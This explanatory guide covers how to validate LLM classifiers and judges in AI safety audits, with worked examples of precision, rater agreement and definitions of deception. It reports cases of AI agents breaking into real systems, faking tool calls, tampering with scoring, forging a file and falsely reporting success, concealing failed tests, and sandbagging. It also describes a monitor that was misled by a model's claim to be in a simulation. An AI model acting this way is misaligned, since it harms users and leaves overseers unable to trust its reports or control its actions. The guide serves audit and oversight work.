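# Validating LLM classifiers for safety audits: accuracy, rater agreement and construct validity

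## What an LLM classifier does in a safety audit and what its validation must show

A safety audit examines an AI model's behaviour for harm, deception or other conduct that its developer or the public would want to know about. Much of the evidence consists of transcripts, which record what users, models and software tools wrote to one another and sometimes include the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). People can read a few hundred transcripts, but for thousands or millions, auditors use an LLM classifier, which is a large language model (LLM) given a fixed prompt to label or score a text. A classifier that scores another model's behaviour in a test is called a judge. Validation tests how far people can rely on a classifier's labels.

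Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. To look for more, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person working full time would need about 75 years to review them at a minute each, so Anthropic's statement that it found no other case as severe depends on an LLM classifier.

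The other investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, whose combined length Semafor likened to 10,000 novels. They ran twelve classifier sweeps over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of the sweeps.

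### From transcript to published claim

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a company's model deceives its users. The auditor collects 10,000 transcripts and writes a rubric for deciding which ones count as deceptive. An LLM classifier, prompted with the rubric, labels every transcript and flags 585 as deceptive. The auditor then reports publicly that the model deceives users in 5.85% of conversations.

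However good its classifier, an audit will miss incidents in transcripts that the classifier never receives. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It left out a set in which Claude also had access, and that set contained the fourth incident.

The next step is the rubric, and each of its rules changes the final number, sometimes by a lot. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes misleading content that a model produces unprompted, misleading content it produces under instruction, and other people's words that it only quotes or refuses. The classifier then judges what the model does with the content, and an ambiguous stance is not enough for a flag. When METR looked for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts, the classifier seemed to apply the criterion narrowly and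 flagged 20% of agents, which METR thought was too low. Earlier estimates, which used laxer criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring, were about 50%.

An LLM judge's prompt can contain more than the rubric. In the pilot study of *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the prompt described the behaviour expected on each item, which gave the judge a strong hint. The judge was also one of the three models under test, so it graded 18 of its own outputs.

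The results also depend on which model applies the prompt. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same instructions and the same requests. Among requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, Llama-3.3-70B rated 81% safe, while Gemma-3-27B rated 13% safe and put most of the rest in a middle category, "dual use". Choosing between these two models, even on price alone, would therefore have changed an audit's finding.

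The transcript can also mislead the classifier. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after the fact, would have caught the incidents, and found that they would have missed the worst one. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. METR's classifiers likewise often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. METR's search for faked tool calls (commands that appear in the record but never ran) turned up 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, but missed several cases that the investigators found without it.

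A transcript may contain one lie or forty, so the auditor has to decide whether to count lies, turns, conversations or agents. Counts can also be too high. METR used its classifiers' output to build a database of about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages between agents, but the message board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR attributed the excess partly to duplicates but mostly to agents' failed attempts to post messages.

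Dividing the number of flagged responses by the total number of responses gives a rate. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, defines its deception rate this way, with an LLM judge deciding which responses are deceptive. This calculation treats every flagged response as deceptive and every unflagged response as not deceptive.

The audit's final claim, about the model itself, can go beyond the evidence even if the rate is measured perfectly. In the experiments in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a model played a seller under explicit instructions not to disclose a transmission fault. The paper acknowledges that the resulting deception rates reflect an incentive the experimenters created. The rates therefore do not estimate how often the model would deceive a buyer of its own accord.

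### What is inside the 585 flags

To see what the classifier's own mistakes do to the published figure, suppose that someone knew the truth about all 10,000 transcripts, and that exactly 100 were deceptive. A confusion matrix sets the truth against the labels:

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

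The 90 are true positives and the 495 false positives. The 10 deceptive transcripts that slipped through are false negatives, and the remaining 9,405 are true negatives. Four ratios describe the table:

- Prevalence is the true share of cases in the material: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%.
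- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 90 of 585, or about 15%.

So the published 5.85% is nearly six times the true rate, and eleven of every thirteen flags are false alarms. This happens with a classifier that most people would call good. It goes wrong on only one honest transcript in twenty, but there are 9,900 honest transcripts for it to go wrong on. In general,

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

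which here is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585. The false alarms contribute 0.0495 of that. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a judge by the same quantities: the true failure rate of the model under test, the judge's true positive rate (sensitivity) and its false positive rate (one minus specificity). With good estimates of the judge's two rates, an analyst can correct the published figure.

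The error rates in the example are plausible. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on agent transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. With the false positive rate held at 5%, as in the example, the strongest models detected nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's abilities).

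Precision needs particular caution because it changes with prevalence even when the classifier stays the same. The human-labelled data in *DECOR* (2026) are about 43% deceptive. If the example's classifier kept its sensitivity and specificity on data with that mix, its precision would be 93%. Someone who validated it there and then ran it on ordinary traffic would expect a handful of false alarms and get hundreds. Raising specificity helps, but precision can remain low when positives are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, its precision is only 47.4%.

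Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, can be high even for a useless classifier when few items should be flagged. The example's classifier is right on 9,495 of 10,000 transcripts, or 95%, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 99%. This problem also occurs in practice. In the pilot of *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, the judge matched the author's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of 54 items, while always giving the most common label would have scored 79.6%. The judge matched the author's label on none of the 11 items that the author had marked as risky.

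It also helps to check the denominator of a reported error rate. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a classifier to find posts in which agents disclosed private information. Annotators read 361 posts that the classifier had not flagged and found 6 real disclosures, which the paper reports as a false negative rate of 1.7%. This is the share of unflagged posts that contained disclosures, but "false negative rate" usually means the share of real disclosures that went unflagged. The two rates can differ greatly. In the running example, they are 0.1% and 10%, respectively.

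### Three questions a validation can answer

Auditors in a real audit don't know that the true number is 100, but they can have people label a small sample and test the classifier on it. The sample is the validation set, a person who labels it is a rater, and the human labels treated as correct are the reference labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, which uses a large set with only the LLM judge's labels and a smaller set with both the judge's labels and human labels.

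The smaller set can be very small. For *LH-Deception* (2025), a human expert spent three hours on a single long interaction and agreed with the judge on 15 of 16 judgments. In the one disagreement, the model under test had cited a source and then proposed a threshold that was not in it. The judge labeled this falsification, but the expert considered it a neutral proposal. With only one expert, we can't tell whether the judge was wrong or whether competent people would disagree about this case.

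A validation can therefore address three separate questions. The first is how often the classifier agrees with a person, which is its single-rater accuracy. The second is how well people agree with each other, or inter-rater reliability, which researchers measure with statistics that discount chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. The third is construct validity, or whether the labels track the concept that the measurement is meant to capture (the construct).

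A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a coding agent might tell its user all the tests passed when two had failed.

Suppose an audit of deception uses a rubric that flags any false statement to the user. In one transcript, the agent makes a false statement because it misread the test log. Two raters and the classifier all flag it, and they agree just as well on the rest of the sample. Despite this agreement, the auditor would be reporting error as deception.

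So the auditor rewrites the rubric to require that the agent knew it was doing something wrong. The raters now have to infer what the agent knew from its chain of thought, and they disagree. One reads "probably fine" as an admission, and the other reads it as carelessness. If the auditor has adjusted the prompt until the classifier reproduces the first rater's labels, the classifier will agree almost perfectly with that rater even though the raters disagree with each other.

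Suppose the raters see only the agent's final message, while the classifier also sees the agent's reasoning, which includes an explicit decision to hide failures. The raters agree that nothing is wrong. The classifier correctly flags the transcript, but its measured accuracy goes down because it disagrees with the raters' labels.

The last case shows why a validation score cannot be better than its reference labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) formally makes the point that if analysts treat an imperfect human label as the truth, the sensitivity and false positive rate they calculate for the judge measure its agreement with that annotator rather than its correctness.

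Published work often does not fully answer even one validation question. *Thinking Out Loud* reports a precision of 83.3% for its deception monitor, but its own authors checked the alerts and did not measure agreement between raters. A check of alerts also cannot show how many deceptions the monitor missed. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) goes further in one respect by multiplying each flag rate by an estimate of precision. In the running example, that would turn 5.85% into 0.9%, which is close to the true rate and too low only because it omits the ten missed cases. But the precision estimates come from another language model, Claude, and the paper states that there was no human agreement study.

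### Four uses of the labels

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to do with the 585 flags. One use is to read through them for kinds of deception that nobody had thought to look for. Most of METR's sweeps worked this way, producing lists of noteworthy passages for follow-up. An auditor with this aim loses time to false alarms but still gets 90 real cases to study.

The same flags are a poor basis for estimating the 5.85% rate, as the table shows. Comparing models raises a further problem. If a second model draws only 400 flags, it may deceive less, or its writing may set off fewer false alarms. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the sequences of actions it evaluates, so an auditor generally cannot measure them on one agent and assume they hold for another.

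The fourth use is to act on single cases, such as by blocking an action or suspending an account. Anthropic has classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as its coding tool, Claude Code. In this use, good average accuracy does not help a user affected by one of the 495 false alarms.

These uses need different evidence, and a classifier can be fit for one but not another. Hall and Thompson judged the models they tested extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance, because the more of the remaining cases they tried to catch, the more false alarms they had to sift through.

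## Defining values, harm or deception before measuring them

A coding agent's honest misreading of its test log counted as deception under an auditor's first rubric. The second rubric required raters to judge what the agent knew, and they disagreed. More labelling would not have solved either problem, because the auditor had not settled what "deception" meant. Political scientists have long had the same trouble defining "democracy", and auditors can borrow their approach.

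### From an idea to a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2002) distinguishes four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the one explicit definition a researcher chooses from these. Indicators are the procedures that turn the definition into scores, which in an LLM audit means the rubric, the prompt and the model that applies them. The scores are the results for individual cases.

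The background concept of deception includes lies, half-truths, bluffs and convenient silences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", would even cover a white object that looks red in a certain light. An audit needs a narrower definition. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents errands in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Amazon. Its systematized concept of deception is a report by the model that materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome, whether or not the model meant to mislead.

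Their indicators are an LLM judge and a rubric with three types of deception. Falsification is a false claim that the record contradicts. Equivocation is evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen. Concealment is leaving a material fact the agent knew out of a report that seems complete. The judge must cite evidence for each, and the agent counts as knowing a command's result only from the turn after the command ran. The judge (Gemini 3.8 Flash, also one of the nine models tested) votes three times on every run. The scores are the resulting labels, which are used to calculate the deception rate.

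In one run, the user wanted the agent to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own "return label" text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label, which is falsification. Another agent told the user about the problem, which counts as honest, although it scored lower on task completion.

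The four levels help most when someone objects to a score. Adcock and Collier ask whether Mexico, before its dominant party gave up power in 2000, deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy. Nobody can answer without knowing which definition of democracy the score was meant to reflect. Similarly, if someone objects that the judge misapplied the definition of deception, evidence from transcripts can settle the dispute. But no validation set can settle whether deception ought to require intent, because that is a disagreement about the concept.

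### Three definitions of deception

A definition of deception could require a false statement, a belief that the statement is false, or an intent to mislead. These often occur together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples where they don't. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the most widely accepted definition of lying, the prisoner has lied, though his statement was true. In another example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true but misleading, because she had a date with him the night before.

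A coding agent could do much the same:

| What the agent does | False statement? | Believes it false? | Intends to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the log and says that all tests passed | Yes | No | No |
| Says that all tests passed, expecting some to have failed, when none did | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says truthfully that the main tests passed, to hide two failures elsewhere | No | No | Yes |
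| Writes "all tests passed" in a sample report that the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No |

Definitions written for AI differ in similar ways. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effect. A system deceives if its signals lead others to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, whatever it intended. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) tries to avoid questions about a model's mind by looking at whether the system acts as though what it said were true. By that criterion, an agent that reports that all tests passed is deceptive if it then quietly edits the failing ones, but may just be wrong if it goes on to release the software.

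The definition of deception can change which task looks worst. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied several measures to the same dialogues, which covered house sales, nutrition advice, charity appeals and bargaining. One measure counted false statements. Another, belief misalignment, compared how far the beliefs of a listener, simulated by a language model, were from the truth before and after the conversation. Of the four tasks, bargaining scored highest on false statements and lowest on belief misalignment, while charity appeals scored the reverse. A developer trying to fix the worst task would therefore have chosen bargaining under the first measure and charity appeals under the second, although scores varied a lot within each task, so the ranking may not be stable.

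Twenty people also rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the count of false statements (0.61). This is some evidence that what those people mean by "deceptive" is closer to belief misalignment. An auditor who wants to know about false statements can still use the count.

Intent is the hardest of the three to establish from a transcript. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it will trade and not admit it. A rubric based only on outcomes would flag those cases, even though the system did not choose to mislead anyone.

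Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false reports: denying a trade the model made, which protects its gains, and admitting to a trade it never made, which gains it nothing. If the model favours only the first, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading the user affects its preference. But the comparison uses the model's internal scores for its possible answers, which an auditor with only transcripts doesn't have. That auditor would do better to define deception by behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues do, and make no claim about motives.

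Even a behavioural definition may raise some questions about the agent's mind. To find concealment, the judge has to decide that the agent knew the missing fact, which it infers from the fact's earlier appearance in the agent's record. An agent that received the fact but overlooked it could therefore be counted as concealing it.

### Harm and values

"Harm" is ambiguous in a different way. An auditor might count breaches of the developer's policy, responses likely to hurt someone, or responses that give people a dangerous ability they lacked, and a single "harmful" label would hide the differences between these. If a policy bans lock-picking instructions, a model that gives them to a locked-out tenant breaches the policy, but nobody is likely to get hurt, and the tenant could have found the same instructions in a library. A model that tells a patient to stop taking heart medication may break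 no written rule and add no capability, but the patient could die. A model that finds an unknown security flaw for the software's maintainers adds a lot of capability, probably for the good.

The definition of harm mattered in a privacy test that Anthropic commissioned before releasing summaries of how people use Claude. Researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users or otherwise violate Anthropic's threat model, which listed the outcomes it considered harmful. They found no violation, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy harm because it identified no person, small group or organisation. Someone with a broader definition could have reported a breach from the same evidence. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) prints the threat model,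 so readers can judge the definition. Anthropic updated the printed version after the test, and it now gives the link to the open-source project as an example of something that is not a privacy harm.

An auditor measuring values mainly needs to specify whether that means the values a text expresses or the values its author holds. If a user asks for a speech by a general who prizes obedience, the speech will express obedience as a value. An audit of expressed values should count it, but an audit of the model's own values should not do so on this evidence alone. Shkolnikov likewise argues that a model does not acquire a goal just because a prompt assigns that goal to a character the model plays. A model may also have a stable preference that never comes up in the conversation.

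### A judge that answered the wrong question

Distinguishing what a text contains from what its author is committed to can also overturn a study's result. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws a claim, made in the study's June 2026 version, that teams of AI agents hallucinated more when every agent saw everything its teammates wrote. The reported rate had risen from 49% to 66%. Rodrigues could not re-score those runs because only the judge's summaries had been saved, but a later version of the experiment had found a similar rise, from 29% to 55%, and its outputs were still available.

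In the main task, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip, but the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. The LLM judge had a list of six facts about the trip and had to flag any that an output contradicted. If the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona, the judge flags the planner for a hallucination even though the planner has caught a teammate's error.

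Rodrigues had three newer judges, from three companies, go through the outputs again. For each fact, they decided whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, gave the correct value or didn't mention the fact. The original judge's score mixed the first two:

rate of wrong mentions = rate of wrong assertions + rate of wrong values attributed to others

Sharing messages changed the rate by −2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to +0.4) when only assertions counted, but raised it by 20 points when attributed values counted as well, based on the same judges' labels. Of 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong city to someone else, one gave the right city, and none asserted the wrong one.

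The newer judges made the same mistake because the question was flawed. The original judge had to decide whether a text contained anything incompatible with a fact, so a sentence that quoted the wrong city counted even when it was reporting a teammate's error. A better judge will follow that instruction more faithfully. More data would not have averaged the mistake out, because agents report more of their teammates' errors when they see more of their teammates' messages, which biased the comparison in one direction.

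The corrected result includes only ten trials with full message sharing, and people have not yet checked the judges' labels. In new trials in November, assertions fell by 5 points when both Claude judges had to label a fact as wrongly asserted, but rose by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. So sharing messages may spread a few real errors. Mentions rose in those trials however the judges' labels were combined. An auditor who used mentions to choose between agents would favour those that don't mention their teammates' mistakes.

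### Questions that force an answer

A classifier can also go wrong because its prompt has no option for reporting nothing. In Anthropic's research tool, Claude reads conversations and answers fixed questions about each one. In August 2026, Anthropic warned outside researchers that if a question requires a judgment on every conversation, Claude will make one even with little evidence. For example, if asked for each user's attitude toward running, Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit down.

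The same thing happens with questions about bad behaviour. When asked for a criticism, Claude will find one, however small, and may describe it in strong terms. It can label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer was given without hedging. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from a research group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

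Anthropic recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option, or asking the question only about conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged. It supports this with examples, not a measured comparison, but the earlier audit illustrates the reasoning. If the auditor asked for the most misleading thing the model said in each of the 10,000 transcripts, the classifier would give 10,000 answers, although only 100 transcripts were deceptive.

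The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* includes the label "none" and specifies when to use it. The label applies to honest mistakes, openly harmful advice, clearly labelled fiction, and responses where a deceptive plan appears in the reasoning but is then dropped.

"Nothing notable" and "can't tell" should be separate labels because they affect the rate differently. Zhang and colleagues leave uncertain cases out of their deception rate and report the share of runs that got a clear verdict. Readers need to know whether a rate includes uncertain cases. If the classifier in the earlier audit had flagged 585 transcripts and labeled 2,000 others "can't tell", the rate would be 5.85% of all transcripts but 7.3% of those with a clear verdict.

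### What a tight rubric leaves out

A precise definition can increase agreement between raters just by narrowing the concept. If deception means only an explicit claim that conflicts with the log, raters will rarely disagree, but they will miss every agent that hides a failure by not mentioning it. This could distort comparisons between models. For most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, falsification made up most of the deceptive runs that the judge could classify by type, but concealment had a larger share for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a rubric limited to false claims would make that model look better than it should.

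Looking back on the work with Collier, Adcock discusses a related criticism, that researchers keep the meanings that matter to them and ignore those that matter to the people they study ("one-sidedness"). A user who relied on an agent's incomplete report could reasonably make this complaint.

But when a rubric is vague, each rater narrows the concept in their own way. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) describes two benchmarks whose crowdworkers had only high-level definitions and had to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, understandings. The same problem arises with LLM judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines three papers that tested judges of "fluency" on the same human-rated summaries. One gave its judge the human raters' definition along with some irrelevant wording, another wrote a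 new definition, and the third gave none. If a judge disagreed with the human ratings, it might have been using a different definition of fluency.

A written definition at least lets other people find what is missing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show how to measure demeaning text about social groups by counting specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They then imagine a colleague pointing out that the list doesn't cover common slurs. Because the patterns are written down, members of those groups can also spot such gaps, even if they know nothing about classifiers.

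A narrow rubric is defensible only if the published claim is equally narrow. An auditor who counted false claims about finished work should report a rate of such claims, not a rate of deception. If the audit needs a broader concept, several narrow labels are better than one vague one. If falsification, equivocation and concealment are reported separately, readers might learn that raters agree on falsification but not on concealment, and could decide how far to trust each figure.

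## Choosing raters and producing reference labels

Suppose the auditor of the 10,000 transcripts has settled on a rubric with separate labels for falsification, equivocation and concealment, plus "none" and "can't tell". The auditor now needs people to apply it to a validation set, and has to decide whom to hire, how many people to hire, which transcripts to give them, whether to show them the classifier's answers, and what to do when they disagree. These decisions can greatly change the classifier's measured performance, even if the classifier stays the same.

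### Who rates

Many researchers label the validation set themselves. They know the rubric and cost nothing extra, but they also know which result they want, and one author's labels may differ from another's. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to screen out not-safe-for-work social media posts, and two of its authors labelled 200 posts to check the classifier. It matched one author on 93.0% of the posts and the other on 84.9%, a difference that readers would not have seen if only one author had done the labelling.

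Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks, are a common alternative to experts, but they may judge a case quite differently. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. All 123 raters lived in the US and rated every conversation. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. In-house trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. On 30%, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse happened.

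A classifier that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would therefore match the crowd on only 66% of conversations. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are probably the better guide to whether a response breaks the company's policy, but the crowd's labels are better evidence of what ordinary users object to.

Some questions need raters with specialist knowledge, since few crowd workers could tell whether advice about heart medication is dangerous. Specialists may also decline to give an answer where an existing dataset has one. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) measured how much an AI assistant improved people's labelling of 50 medical images. Against the labels in a public repository, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3%. But those labels gave definite answers for 23 images that a panel of radiologists graded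 as indeterminate. On the other 27, the gain was smaller (78.4% to 80.8%) and not statistically significant.

When an audit is about harm to a particular group, members of that group may notice harm that others miss. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from people who belonged to neither group. A general pool of raters may include too few people from these groups to affect a majority vote.

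### How many raters, and which items

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. That is enough to catch a careless mistake, but not to establish what most people think about a borderline case. If 60% of people would call a conversation safe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 32% of the time. With 101 raters, the chance falls to about 2%, though the majority label still doesn't show that 40% of people disagree. Few audits can afford 101 raters per conversation, but an auditor could have two or three people label every item and a much larger panel label a small subset, to see how far to trust the small panels' majorities.

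Choosing items for raters to label is difficult when the behaviour is rare. In the running example, a random sample of 200 transcripts would contain about two deceptive ones, so the auditor has to look for likely cases, usually with a model's help. Epstein and colleagues wanted posts that expressed each of 19 values, including rare ones, so they had GPT-4o score each post from 0 to 6 on every value and favoured posts that scored at least 4. They designed this screen to include doubtful cases, but a post that expressed humility in a way GPT-4o failed to detect was still less likely to reach a human rater.

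Drawing the validation set only from the 585 flagged transcripts makes this problem worse, because none of the ten missed transcripts can appear in it. The set should also include a random sample of unflagged transcripts. The auditor should record each transcript's probability of selection and will need it later to calculate rates.

Filters can also remove difficult items. Before sampling, Epstein and colleagues dropped 37% of posts because a model rated them hard to understand. This was reasonable for their purposes, but people probably disagree more about confusing posts than clear ones, so agreement on unfiltered feeds would probably be lower than they measured.

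### Blind labelling and verification

In blind labelling, raters apply the rubric without seeing the classifier's answer. In verification, they see the answer and decide whether it is acceptable. Verification usually gives higher agreement, partly because a rater can accept a label they would not have chosen.

For example, a coding agent sees two tests fail and then tells its user that "the core tests pass, and some edge cases may need another look". The classifier labels this report "equivocation", and two raters who see the label both accept it as reasonable. If they had worked blind, one might have chosen "concealment", because the report never mentions the failures, and the other "falsification", because one of the failed tests was arguably a core test.

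A suggested label directs a rater's attention to the evidence for it, and accepting it takes less effort than working out an alternative. Raters who accept most suggestions also look consistent with each other. Two raters who each accept 90% of labels at random will agree 82% of the time, which is one reason to use statistics that correct for chance.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how showing raters an LLM's suggestions affects the LLM's score against their labels. In their main experiment, crowd workers applied 20 labels to 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three applied it. One group worked blind, while other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each group's labels with F1, which combines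 precision and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against those from raters who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters saw its suggestions instead.

The suggestions also changed what an analyst would have concluded about the conversations. Blind raters found 4 quotes in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Agreement between raters also rose. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five raters applied 38% of them, compared with 8% when raters worked blind. The suggestions didn't save time, although raters who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were.

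Perhaps the suggestions helped people notice things they had overlooked. In the project behind *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classified speakers from what they said, human raters missed, for example, that an Italian speaker was probably vegetarian, but a model inferred it from the speaker's complaint that something didn't look vegetarian. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent ground truth, so they couldn't check whether the assisted labels were better. Even if the labels were better, they would be a poor test of GPT-4, because GPT-4 had helped produce them.

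*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found little difference between the two methods. Two people checked a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 Polish texts, and they agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the raters labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers used verification for the next 160 texts. Two raters and 40 texts are weak evidence. Unlike GPT-4's labels, though, this model's were already close to what people chose on their own, which may be why seeing them made less difference. An auditor can find out which situation applies only by having people label at least some items blind.

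Verification results also depend on the raters' attitudes to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that a model had filled in for tables of emissions data. Those with more negative attitudes to AI changed more labels, including some that were correct, but were still more accurate overall because they missed fewer of the model's mistakes. Raters with more positive attitudes would have made the model look better, even though the task had right answers.

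Blind labelling measures how often a person with the same rubric independently reaches the classifier's label, whereas verification measures how often a person who has seen that label accepts it. Verification may be enough when an auditor uses flags as leads for further reading. An auditor who publishes a rate needs blind labels. Any report of "human agreement" should state whether the raters had seen the classifier's labels.

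### Resolving disagreements

*WhoSaidIt* combined the two methods. Raters labelled first and saw the model's answers only afterwards, and an expert then adjudicated a subset focused on disagreements. This keeps the first labels independent, but an auditor has to be careful when using the adjudicated labels to calculate accuracy.

Suppose a rater and the classifier agree on 160 of 200 transcripts, or 80%. An expert reviews the other 40 and sides with the classifier on 15, which raises the classifier's measured accuracy to 87.5%. The review could not have lowered the figure, because nobody rechecked the 160. If the rater and the classifier had made the same mistake on 10 of those, the correct figure would be 82.5%. The auditor can reduce this bias by adding a random sample of the agreed transcripts to the expert's review and hiding which label came from the classifier.

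For the DICES conversations, one expert gave each label and a pool of five experts then verified it. This is a sensible check on the first expert, but it is weaker evidence than five blind labels would be.

A majority vote takes less work than adjudication, and discussion between raters can expose misreadings, but all three methods reduce several opinions to one label. Auditors should keep each rater's original label, because the final label doesn't show whether the raters were unanimous or split three to two.

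### How platforms check their moderators

Social media companies face a similar task on a much larger scale. A company trains its moderators on a written policy and can test them with gold-standard items, which are posts its policy team has already labeled. In double review, two moderators judge the same post. Quality auditors re-examine a sample of finished decisions, and users can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

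Easy test questions can catch raters who aren't reading, but not raters who defer to a model on hard items. Schroeder and colleagues used something like gold-standard items. They hid two test questions among each rater's quotes, choosing questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. The failure rate was 11.6% and did not change significantly when raters saw a model's suggestions, even though their other labels changed a lot.

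Under Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), providers of online services that transmit or host users' content must publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated systems. Small companies are mostly exempt. Article 42 also requires very large platforms to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language and report the number, qualifications and language skills of their human moderators. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets common templates for these reports.

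Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that the DSA requires platforms to report accuracy without specifying what counts as a correct label or which data to test on. They also noted that plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, as in the earlier example of a classifier that never flags anything. A platform could therefore comply with the law and still publish an accuracy figure from which readers learn very little.

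For these reasons, TikTok's recent figures are hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. For the second half, according to Social Media Today, the company reported that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". The error rate may have tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, or the 99.2% and 97.6% figures may measure different things. If "confirmed" means that reviewers saw each decision and let it stand, the 97.6% figure comes from verification.

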